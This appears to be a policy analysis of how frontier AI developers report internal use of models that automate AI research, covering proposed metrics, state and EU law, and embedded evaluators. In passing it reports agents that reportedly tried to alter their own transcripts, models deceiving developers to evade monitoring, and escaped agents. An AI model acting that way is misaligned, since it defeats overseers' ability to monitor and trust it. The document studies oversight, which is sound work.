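| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff raise concerns | Evidence of whether someone could stop a misuse | Bad publicity; managers may avoid looking for problems they would have to report |

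One definition of internal deployment covers any model that does AI research, generates training data, tests other models or maintains the company's core systems, even if customers can use it too. If the definition covered only unreleased models, a company could leave out of its reports a public coding agent that was helping to build its successor.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risks by publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This works well for trade secrets but less well for embarrassing information, because a regulator may still object to what it reads. For the public, the possibility that a regulator will object is a reason to require the report.

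For companies unwilling to report everything, they suggest starting with four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

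The four questions were chosen partly because answering them would be a small burden on companies, which already disclose some of the answers. Readers would learn a good deal about supervision from the answers. But none of the questions covers the speed of the research, so a company could answer all four fully without revealing that its rate of progress had tripled.

### Where the lists agree

The lists from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Institute for Progress (IFP) focus more on progress. The table compares them with the full set of questions from Charnock and colleagues.

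| Information | CSET | IFP | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes, a few public ones |
| Long and untidy tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Work delegated to AI | Size and difficulty of tasks | Size and difficulty of tasks | Kinds of task, time unsteered |
| Pace of progress | Yes | Yes, with its causes | No |
| Computing for AI-designed experiments | Yes | Yes | No, but asks for internal models' share of computing |
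| Human review | How often | How often, for each kind of task | Share of training changes, and method |
| Gap between internal and public models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research staff numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Researchers' impressions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safeguards and risk management | No | Yes | Yes, in most detail |
| Incidents | No | Yes | Response plans; recent incidents in the discussion |
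| Plans for future training runs | No | No | No |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues, whose paper Charnock and colleagues use throughout, propose another set of metrics. According to OwnYourAI's *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a summary for businesses, these include shifts in capital spending, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert controls.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the lists are not independent. IFP based its list partly on CSET's, Saif Khan helped write both, and Charnock and colleagues also drew on the CSET workshop. The lists mostly reflect what one fairly small group of specialists considers important.

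The last row is the most serious omission. When research moves fast, institutions may need notice before an event, but indicators cover only what has already happened. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their next training run secret, but they could tell a government about it in confidence.

### Scheduled reports and event reports

A company could add a section on internal use to the system card it publishes with each new model. This would be convenient, but it would omit research unrelated to that model, and the timing would depend on the company's release schedule. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly.

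News in a quarterly report can be three months old when it arrives, even if the company writes the report instantly. Under the assumptions used earlier, a government that needs a month to respond could tolerate only a two-month delay when research runs at twice its ordinary speed. A monthly report would meet that limit. With a quarterly report, the government would have to rely on the company to recognise every important change and report it separately.

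Companies sometimes fail to recognise such changes, as OpenAI's early handling of the Hugging Face alerts showed. If they report only events, the absence of a report can mean that nothing happened or that nobody noticed. A monthly report makes someone look at the figures, and a missing one is easy to spot. Event reports are still necessary for thefts, escaped agents and the start of full automation, because a month is too long to wait.

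Charnock and colleagues leave "significant change" for others to define, but they describe one promising approach by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A company would write a safety case, a structured argument that its current use of a model is safe enough, and report again whenever a change invalidated that argument. A large jump in ability would require a full new report, while a quarter with little change might need only a page confirming the previous report. This would save work, but the company would decide whether its own argument still held, and it might rush the reports when changes were frequent.

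### Thresholds that someone can check

An event report needs a threshold to trigger it, and many existing thresholds are too vague to check. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's concern about "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". A model that saves each engineer an hour a week could fit that description. Toner and colleagues cite a 2024 statement in which Hinton, Bengio and other scientists suggested autonomous replication or improvement as the first red line. A coding agent that fixes a bug in its own software has arguably crossed that line.

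The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, found no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. It has begun the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, with an initial grant of $875,000, to set risk thresholds that people can act on and to work out who should respond when a system crosses one. Krystal Jackson, who leads the work, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements of people and AI systems need stronger safeguards.

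A checkable threshold might read: "In any 30-day period, experiments designed by AI used more than half of the company's experimental computing, and most of those designs were launched without a person's approval." The company's scheduling and approval records would show whether it had crossed the threshold, and two examiners with the same records should agree. The rule would still have to define "designed by AI", and a company could avoid it by having someone click "approve" on everything. A vague rule would leave the same loophole and make it harder to prove that a company had used it.

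Some thresholds also need a rule for uncertainty. Suppose companies must report when research reaches twice its ordinary speed. METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. If the rule uses the central estimate, Anthropic has to report. If it uses the low end, the company could be well past the threshold before it has to tell anyone. Since reporting is much less burdensome than halting research, it would make sense to use the central estimate for reporting and require stronger evidence for a pause.

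Precise thresholds could also help people with different expectations agree on restrictions. Fist and colleagues point out that some disagreements over slowing AI research come from different predictions about how much automation and acceleration are possible. Someone who thinks a fivefold speed-up will never happen loses little by agreeing now to restrictions that would begin at that point.

### Who should see what

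Toner and colleagues suggest that governments could receive detailed information while the public gets a general summary. Independent evaluators need a third level of access, because their job is to examine the evidence behind both. The information could be divided like this:

| Information | Public | Government, in confidence | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation and pace of progress | Rounded figures and how the company calculated them | Monthly figures with margins of error | The records behind the figures |
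| Use of computing power | Broad trend | Percentage for each main use | Job logs |
| Safeguards | General description | Known weaknesses and planned repairs | The working system and test results |
| Incidents | Account once disclosure is safe | Prompt notice | Agent transcripts and staff interviews |
| Planned training runs | Nothing specific | Date, size and the AI systems' role | The plan itself |
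| Training methods | Nothing | Nothing in routine reports | Read on the premises if needed |

IFP would make more of this public. Fist and colleagues argue that leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the general technical facts, and that the public interest in company-level automation outweighs the commercial cost. They make an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs. But they don't want a law requiring companies to publish the automation metrics, and would reserve such laws for information about risk management.

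Toner and colleagues see drawbacks in compulsory reporting. Some people with government experience at the CSET workshop praised companies' willingness to share information informally, and a strict duty might lead companies to give their lawyers more say over what officials hear. A list of required disclosures fixed in law could also go out of date. These are good reasons to let an agency revise the list, but weaker reasons to rely on goodwill, which a company may withdraw just when its progress is of most interest to officials.

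### Total research transparency and its alternatives

AI 2040, a published scenario and plan for managing advanced AI, goes much further than any reporting rule. It recommends making nearly all frontier AI research public as it happens, including algorithms, code and documentation. The models and much of the training data would stay inside secure data centres, where anyone could buy computing time to run experiments on the newest models.

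To prevent theft, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and publish a copy of everything that left. Even at that speed, someone who controlled the whole connection could copy out a two-terabyte model in about 23 days, so the limit would work only if people noticed what was going out.

The paper compares this proposal with three others and roughly estimates how much algorithmic knowledge would leak under the ones that allow research to continue.

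| Option | What outsiders could see | Estimated leak of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, at once | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports by US and Chinese auditors, with sensitive parts removed | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, with researchers and auditors confined to the site | 14% |
| Ban on research that needs large amounts of computing | Little research left to see | No estimate, since there would be few new algorithms |

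The main argument for publishing the research is that governments would make better decisions. If only officials and companies can see it, officials have to take technical advice from employees of the companies they are trying to regulate. Publication would let academics and rival companies find mistakes, and help courts judge whether a regulator was treating companies fairly. It would also give companies less reason to race, since they would gain little from a discovery that competitors could copy the same day.

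The authors accept that more algorithms would reach secret projects, but think this is less dangerous than bad regulation. They also warn that requiring companies to publish every result could lead to "safety theater", with companies avoiding research that might make their models look bad. They expect leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan.

Their preference for openness assumes an agreement in which the United States and China limit the speed of AI development and can check each other's compliance. Without such an agreement, publishing every new algorithm would probably speed up research at any company with enough chips to use it. Filtered reports are less ambitious, but a government could start asking for them without a treaty.

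### One report from an imaginary company

Suppose a frontier developer called Larkfield AI sends its government a confidential one-page report on 5 April. Larkfield considers 15 index points a year its normal rate of progress, and it released no new public model in March.

| Measure | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| Research led by AI, weighted by human hours saved | 41% | 44% |
| Index points gained in the past six months | 12 | 13.5 |
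| Experimental computing used by AI-designed experiments | 22% | 38% |
| Staff hours per accepted improvement | 61 | 35 |
| Training changes reviewed by a human expert | 96% | 71% |
| Best internal model's lead over best public model | 5 points | 8.5 points |
| Incidents under investigation | 1 | 3 |
| Planned in the next 60 days | None | Full-scale training run on 28 April; agents designed most of the recipe |

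The first line suggests that little has changed, but the third and fifth suggest that agents now choose many more of the experiments and that people check a smaller share of the results. That share could fall without reviewers becoming careless. If the number of training changes rose from 500 in February to 800 in March, experts reviewed 568 in March, up from 480, and still fell behind.

The progress figures are harder to interpret. Over six months, 12 points is 1.6 times Larkfield's ordinary rate and 13.5 points is 1.8 times. These six-month totals obscure a larger increase in the latest month. In March alone, the internal model's lead grew by 3.5 points, or 2.8 times the ordinary rate. Research may have sped up sharply, or a model that was months in the making may have finished training in March. Measurement error could also account for much of the change.

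A reader could not tell from this page whether Larkfield had fully automated its research, whether its models were safe or whether the figures were true. The reader also could not tell whether the improvements that now take 35 hours are as valuable as those that took 61. The three incidents might be serious, or they might be small ones that Larkfield has become better at finding.

An official reading the page would still have reason to ask which changes went unreviewed and whether any of them affected the safety tests. The planned training run makes those questions urgent, because a fault in an AI-designed recipe could pass into the next model. Because the page lists the run, officials have 23 days to get answers before it begins. Otherwise, the government might have learned about it from the next monthly report, a week after it began.

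## What the law requires companies to disclose about internal use

Larkfield's one-page report contains much more than California, New York or Illinois would require. These states make the largest developers give officials confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months. None requires figures on how much of the research AI leads, how fast the models are improving or what the company plans to train next. European rules can require more detail, but mostly only after a company puts a model on the market.

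### Three similar state laws

California acted first with *SB 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a list of bills from Cal OES (2025), the state's emergency services office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. That act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and much of its wording matches California's.

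All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A model meets this definition even if the company never releases it. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to send summaries about internal use.

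| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general also receives incident reports |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
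| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Developers must register | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million per violation |
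| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The source for the Illinois penalty is a Daily Herald report published before the bill became law. That report gives 2028 as the effective date, while BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives 1 January 2027. Both dates appear in the act. Developers must register from the start of 2027, but they don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028. The act sets no separate start date for the duty to send summaries about internal use. Read literally, that duty begins with the act in 2027, but it is in the section on frameworks, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply until 2028.

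These penalties are small for a frontier developer. At OpenAI's median of $2,400 per researcher per day, about 420 researchers would use $1 million worth of agents in a day. A company might still comply to avoid a public lawsuit from a state attorney general. In California and New York, the main penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but neither state's act sets a fine for failing to do so.

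Under the revenue threshold, a start-up with investor funding but no sales could be exempt from providing these summaries, even if it trains a frontier model and automates its research. The computing threshold could also become less useful as training gets more efficient. If a company built an excellent research agent with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would not have to assess that model for these summaries, even if the agent did more of the research than the company's larger models.

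### Incident reports

A company can automate all of its research without causing what these laws call a critical safety incident. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
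- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind of incident can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a thief copied the weights of a company's best research model, the company would not have to report it under this definition unless the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the amendments that weakened the bill, including one that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm and another that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

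The incidents of 2026 show how narrow the definition is. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted, because nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify, because the agents reportedly tried to alter their own transcripts. Lawyers could dispute whether that deceived OpenAI and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In New York and Illinois, the reporting deadline runs from when a company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so a long internal investigation does not excuse a delay. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. None of the three states counts from the incident itself, so a company that left the relevant logs unread for 54 days, as OpenAI may have done in the Medicare case, would not have missed the deadline.

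### What the summaries can leave out

Automating AI research is not an incident, so officials would have to learn of it from the periodic summaries. A developer must send "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", wording that gives the company a lot of discretion over what to disclose.

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The definition does not include the speed of research, so a company whose research had become five times faster could sincerely conclude that its safeguards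 were adequate and summarise that conclusion without disclosing the speedup.

The word "any" also means that this clause does not itself require an assessment. Other clauses partly make up for this by requiring a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can be fined for not following the framework, but it also writes the framework, so it has much of the control over how often it does an assessment and what the assessment covers. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal models a developer must disclose.

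California also lets the company choose any reasonable timetable, possibly even a six-month one, as long as it tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York and Illinois, officials have to agree to any interval other than three months, which is a small but useful difference.

The public will not see the summaries. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an amendment removed assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. All three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. California's emergency office must report to the legislature and governor every year from 2027, but only on critical safety incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form. New York's annual reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029, and both can include anything officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier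 models. Officials in those two states could report, in general terms, that some developers had automated their research, but they are not required to.

Other parts of government might not see the summaries either. New York's office has discretion to share them with other government bodies. California's law has a similar clause for incident reports and employee reports, but the clause does not mention the summaries, and the law limits access to them to staff with a specific need to know. This limit protects trade secrets, but it also means that a few people in an emergency management office could be the only officials in the United States who have read about a company's research agents, and it is unclear what they could do with the information.

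### Which loopholes have lawmakers closed?

Kwon and Casper examined the California and New York laws in January 2026 and found several ways for internal systems to avoid scrutiny. The best known comes from the word "extensively", which neither state defined. A developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The word could refer to the number of agents, the hours they run, or how far the company relies on their results. A model can also go from a small trial to everyday use so gradually that nobody makes a decision that would trigger this review.

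Companies also decide which changes to a model count as major, so a company that retrains its system daily could class every change as minor, even if together they were large. A quarterly summary would eventually reflect the accumulated changes, but officials would see only the company's description of the system, not the test results behind it.

Officials may not even know which companies to ask, a problem that New York's law partly addressed. The text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January requires every large developer to file a statement with its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and to renew it when any of these change materially. Replacing all of a company's researchers with AI agents would not change any of these details, so the statements identify developers but do not describe their internal systems.

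Since Kwon and Casper wrote, lawmakers have narrowed some of these gaps:

| Gap | What has changed since January 2026 | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Extensive" internal use has no definition | Illinois used the same phrase without defining it | No |
| Companies decide which model changes matter | Illinois took the same approach | No |
| Officials may not know which companies are covered | Illinois added a register; California still has none | Partly |
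| Officials receive summaries, not test data | Illinois also requires only summaries | No |
| Nobody independent checks the summaries | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028 | Partly, in one state |

The version Hochul signed in March did not help, because it contained the provisions that Kwon and Casper had already criticised. Illinois's audit requirement is the most important change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states requires audits. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the whole section on frameworks, which includes the duty to send summaries about internal use. A company that had quietly stopped sending summaries would therefore risk failing the audit, but one that sent thin summaries might pass, because the auditor tests only compliance and the law does not require much detail.

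New York could close more of the gaps without passing another law. Its new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could define "extensive" use, or perhaps require a developer to give notice before letting agents run its research without people. California's Department of Technology has less power. From 2027 it must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this requirement doesn't cover the term "extensively", and only the legislature can adopt the updates.

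New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover research agents running in Texas for staff in California. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. If a company automated its research under a secret military contract, California might receive no disclosures about it.

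### California's new laws on auditors

California has since passed two laws about the people who check AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom approved one of them, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and models. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify these organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website.

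Newsom signed AB 1405 at the same time. CIO Dive reports that the law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires companies to disclose internal use. Under SB 813, developers can choose not to work with the certified organisations, so a company that automates its research doesn't have to tell anyone or meet any deadline. AB 1405's registry is for auditors, not the companies they examine. The two laws could still make other rules work better. For example, Illinois will need qualified auditors in 2028, and a developer could look for one on California's registry.

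### The European dispute

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an interface, tools and permission to run code. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

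The dispute is about whether the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to a model that a company only uses itself. The Act covers an AI system once a company puts it into service, including for its own use. For general-purpose models, however, the article on scope mentions only placing them on the market. On a narrow reading, a developer could use its best model internally for a year and have no duties to the Commission under the model rules until it released the model.

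Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. A research agent needs tools and access to the company's computers, so in practice it is a system, and using it internally puts that system into service. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, then treats the model inside such a system as if the company had placed it on the market. This reading would cover most internal models that do real work.

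Under the same recital, however, the model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. A developer could describe its research in those terms. The Commission could answer that research on the next model is essential to selling that model. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own, and Kwon and Casper describe the main boundaries as untested.

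Companies might also rely on two exceptions for research. One covers systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this fits an experimental model built to study safety, but not agents that speed up commercial development. The other covers research, testing and development before a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Kwon and Casper read this second exception as ending when internal use begins, though a company would probably prefer to read it as lasting until release.

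Another part of the Act suggests that some duties can begin during training. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so it is still unclear whether this rule covers a company that only uses its model internally. Even if it does, the notification would reveal that the model exists, but not that it had taken over the company's research.

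The broad reading seems better suited to agents that staff use every day inside the EU. It is much less certain to cover an American company that runs its research agents entirely in the United States, because it depends on a system being put into service in the EU. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, companies have a respectable legal argument for waiting.

The Code of Practice doesn't settle the question either, because it applies only to models that the Act already covers. The Code is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, and its signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Its most useful requirement is a detailed Model Report. Charnock and colleagues quote a measure under which this report must describe how the model has been used, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The Commission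 would learn a lot about automated research from this description.

A company does not owe the Model Report until it places the model on the market. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper find that European regulators mainly receive reports of serious incidents and the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. If a model used internally is already on sale, the company must update its report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools or more computing power, but the company decides which changes are material.

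### What is voluntary or only proposed

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. An auditor could learn about automated research through the accord, but because it is voluntary, it gives neither a government nor the public a legal right to that information.

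The proposed federal FRONTIER Act includes a power of suspension, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act lack. Such a power is useful only if officials know about the research in time. An earlier federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would not have ensured that they did. Kwon and Casper explain that it would have let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have needed to know which company to ask. The bill would also have banned developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defined deployment as release outside the company. A developer could therefore have run a very capable research system internally for years without triggering the ban.

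A federal law could leave officials knowing less. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal act that replaced the state laws without requiring reports on internal use would end California's summaries. Illinois protected part of its system by letting developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if the federal rules are similarly strict on incidents and also require independent audits. That protection works only if Congress does not override the state law.

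Britain has no equivalent duty. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute was still planning voluntary standards that would cover the transparency of automated research, and the proposed G20 compact was also at an early stage. If the standards include notice of full automation, they could be useful well before any treaty, since the institute already has working relationships with several developers. But a company that objected could decline, as Anthropic did when it withheld a model from the institute's testers.

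### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's share sale brought it under rules that protect investors. American listed companies publish annual reports and, traditionally, quarterly ones. They must also announce certain events within four business days, including a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

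A listed company has no general duty to publish every important fact immediately, and full automation of research is not on the list of events that require a prompt announcement. The company may keep trade secrets but may not mislead investors. If Anthropic told investors that people directed all of its research, and kept saying so after it stopped being true, it could be liable for a false statement. State AI laws have narrower bans on false statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer follows its framework.

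Periodic reports could also reveal automation indirectly. Management has to discuss known trends that are likely to have a material effect on the business, and a company that replaced much of its research staff with agents might spend far less on salaries and far more on computing. A careful analyst could notice the change, but the same figures would fit a company that was just buying more chips, and companies don't have to publish how much faster automation has made their research.

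Share-trading rules put some pressure on companies to disclose sooner. A company that knows something material generally has to disclose it before selling more shares, and executives who know it can't trade until it is public. But the company can also wait to disclose if it holds off on selling shares and tells its executives not to trade. Listing can also delay disclosure for a while, as the quiet period after Anthropic's share sale may have done with its perplexity scores.

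A stock market listing makes it more likely that the public will eventually hear about a company's automation of AI research, but it does much less to ensure that anyone hears in time to act. Investors need to know about dangers that could reduce the company's value, which aren't always the dangers that matter most to everyone else. Developers without listed securities generally don't have to publish the reports required of listed companies.

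### A company automates its research on 1 March 2027

Suppose a large frontier developer lets its AI agents take over all of its research on 1 March 2027. Nothing goes wrong, and the company releases no new model. It has offices in California, New York and Illinois, its shares trade in the United States, and it has signed the European Code of Practice.

On 1 March it doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company. There is no incident to report, and no new release that would require a public transparency report. The first duties that might produce any information are these:

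| Who might hear | What the company must send | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | By 31 March if it reports at the end of each quarter; by about 28 May if it last reported on 28 February; possibly later on another schedule |
| New York's new office | The same kind of summary | About 1 April if the first three months run from 1 January; later if the office has agreed to it |
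| Illinois's emergency agency | The same kind of summary | About 1 April if the duty began in January; perhaps not until 2028 |
| European Commission | Possibly an updated Model Report, if the agents run on a model already on sale in the EU and the company considers the change material | Depends on the company's judgement and on how the Act applies |
| Investors | A periodic report, if the change is material | Around the middle of May for the first quarter |
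| The public | A revised safety framework, but only if the company has materially changed it | 31 March, if it made the change on 1 March |
| British and US federal testing bodies | Nothing compulsory | No deadline |

The framework is the most likely source of early public information. If the company has promised in it that a person will approve every major experiment, the company would have to change that promise before automating the approvals, or risk a fine for violating it. California and New York both require the company to publish a material change within 30 days, with a justification. If the framework is vague about human approval, the company could automate the approvals without changing it.

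The company will probably send its summaries, but they need not mention what happened on 1 March. Suppose it assessed its agents in February, found no material risk of catastrophe and reported this to California on the last day of the month. It could then wait until late May to send another summary. If its research ran at ten times the ordinary rate in the meantime, it would have made almost two and a half years of ordinary progress, and it could still truthfully report in the new summary that it had found no material risk of catastrophe.

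## How outsiders could check what a company reports

Stricter reporting rules would make it harder for a company to leave full automation out of its summaries, but officials would still depend on figures the company chose and calculated itself.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how a self-assessment can go wrong even if nobody lies. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on a weak staff survey, and METR pointed out that it also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold by then. The public learned of that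 judgement 113 days after 15 July.

Outsiders know about these weaknesses only because Anthropic let METR look. A company that allows no outside review may have made worse mistakes, but its reports will show fewer problems. A good check therefore has to test both whether the figures are right and whether the company is measuring what would reveal a speed-up.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an independent examiner who works inside a company with continuing access to its systems, records and staff. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four risk areas, including automated research. He also called for a government agency to have the power to block dangerous models. On 12 September he pledged to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic without waiting for a law. Sam Altman,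 OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and to give evaluators "employee-like access".

Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October, cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, because they feared for their trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work.

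Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but Anthropic kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. These answers don't necessarily contradict Reuters' sources, one of whom thought Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. A right to redact can also give a company much of the control over reports that a right to approve would, because evidence that a model is dangerous is sometimes a trade secret.

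Anthropic then announced its arrangement in October, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November. The terms in the table come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Company | Work and access | Publication |
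|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval |
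| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, at an early stage | More limited rights than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of monitoring | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information |
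| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei promised. An Anthropic co-founder explained in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this position is separate from the eleven-week study that produced the estimate of doubled progress.

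OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that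 it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

For automated research, the scope of the assessments is a bigger problem than the assessors' access. OpenAI's first assessments cover whether its models misbehave and whether its safeguards would detect it. None of the four assessors has the job of measuring how much AI contributes to OpenAI's research, or how fast that research is going. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a fully automated research programme would probably run on such a model. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they would reach people outside the management but not outside OpenAI.

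These evaluators also lack a clear way to warn a government. Under Transluce's terms, disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. The terms Reuters describes for METR at Anthropic cover publication but include no right to alert officials privately. An evaluator who discovered that agents had taken over the research might therefore have to write a report, wait for redactions and publish it before any minister learned of the discovery.

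Outside evaluators can work without payment from the companies they assess. METR doesn't charge them, and its *Updates* page records funding commitments of around $71 million over six months. Transluce isn't accepting payment either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. But an evaluator who takes no money still needs the company to let it back in. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, told readers of their report on the Hugging Face incident that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

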